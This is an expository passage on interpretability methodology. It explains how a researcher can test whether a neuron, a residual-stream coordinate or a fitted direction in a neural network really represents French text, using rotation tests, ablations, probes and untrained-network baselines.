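The last row is the easiest to get wrong because some common similarity measures ignore the choice of axes. Representational similarity analysis, for example, measures the distances between a network's activation vectors for each pair of inputs, then compares these distances across networks. Rotations preserve distances, so network A and its rotated copy B would be perfectly similar by this measure, even though coordinate 7 represents French only in A. De Varda and colleagues point out that such measures can't detect whether two networks agree on their axes. Matching single units can detect this, but the score means little until the researcher compares it with the score after a rotation.

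#### An MLP neuron

Suppose neuron 7 of an MLP layer activates strongly on French text. The activation function gives the researcher a reason to expect that some neurons in the layer are interpretable, and a rotation test on the layer's activations would show whether they are. She also has to check text that activates neuron 7 only weakly before she can claim that it represents French.

A researcher who claims only that a neuron helps the model continue French text in French doesn't need to rotate anything. She can fix the neuron at its average value, see whether French continuations become less likely, and do the same with other neurons that are about equally active for comparison.

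#### A coordinate of the residual stream

For coordinate 7 of the stream, she should start with a much lower expectation and demand more evidence. If she found it by searching the whole stream for a French coordinate, she should compare it with the best rotated coordinate on new texts. She should also check whether it is an outlier, since a coordinate with unusually large values can look important for reasons unrelated to French.

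If the coordinate passes, she should then train a probe on all the coordinates. If the probe detects French much better than coordinate 7 does, coordinate 7 probably carries only part of what the stream represents about French, and the probe's direction is the better one to study.

#### A fitted direction

A rotation test is of little use for a direction that a researcher fitted with a probe, distributed alignment search or a dictionary, because that direction should easily beat random ones on the texts she used to fit it. The risk is that the fitting procedure would have found something similar in any network.

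A researcher who fits a direction for French should repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, not only test the finished direction. If the direction comes from a dictionary, she should also retrain the dictionary from new random weights and see whether the same feature returns. To claim that the model uses the direction, she has to edit it on inputs that were not used to fit it. To claim that it means French and nothing else, she has to check it on ordinary text, as she would a neuron.
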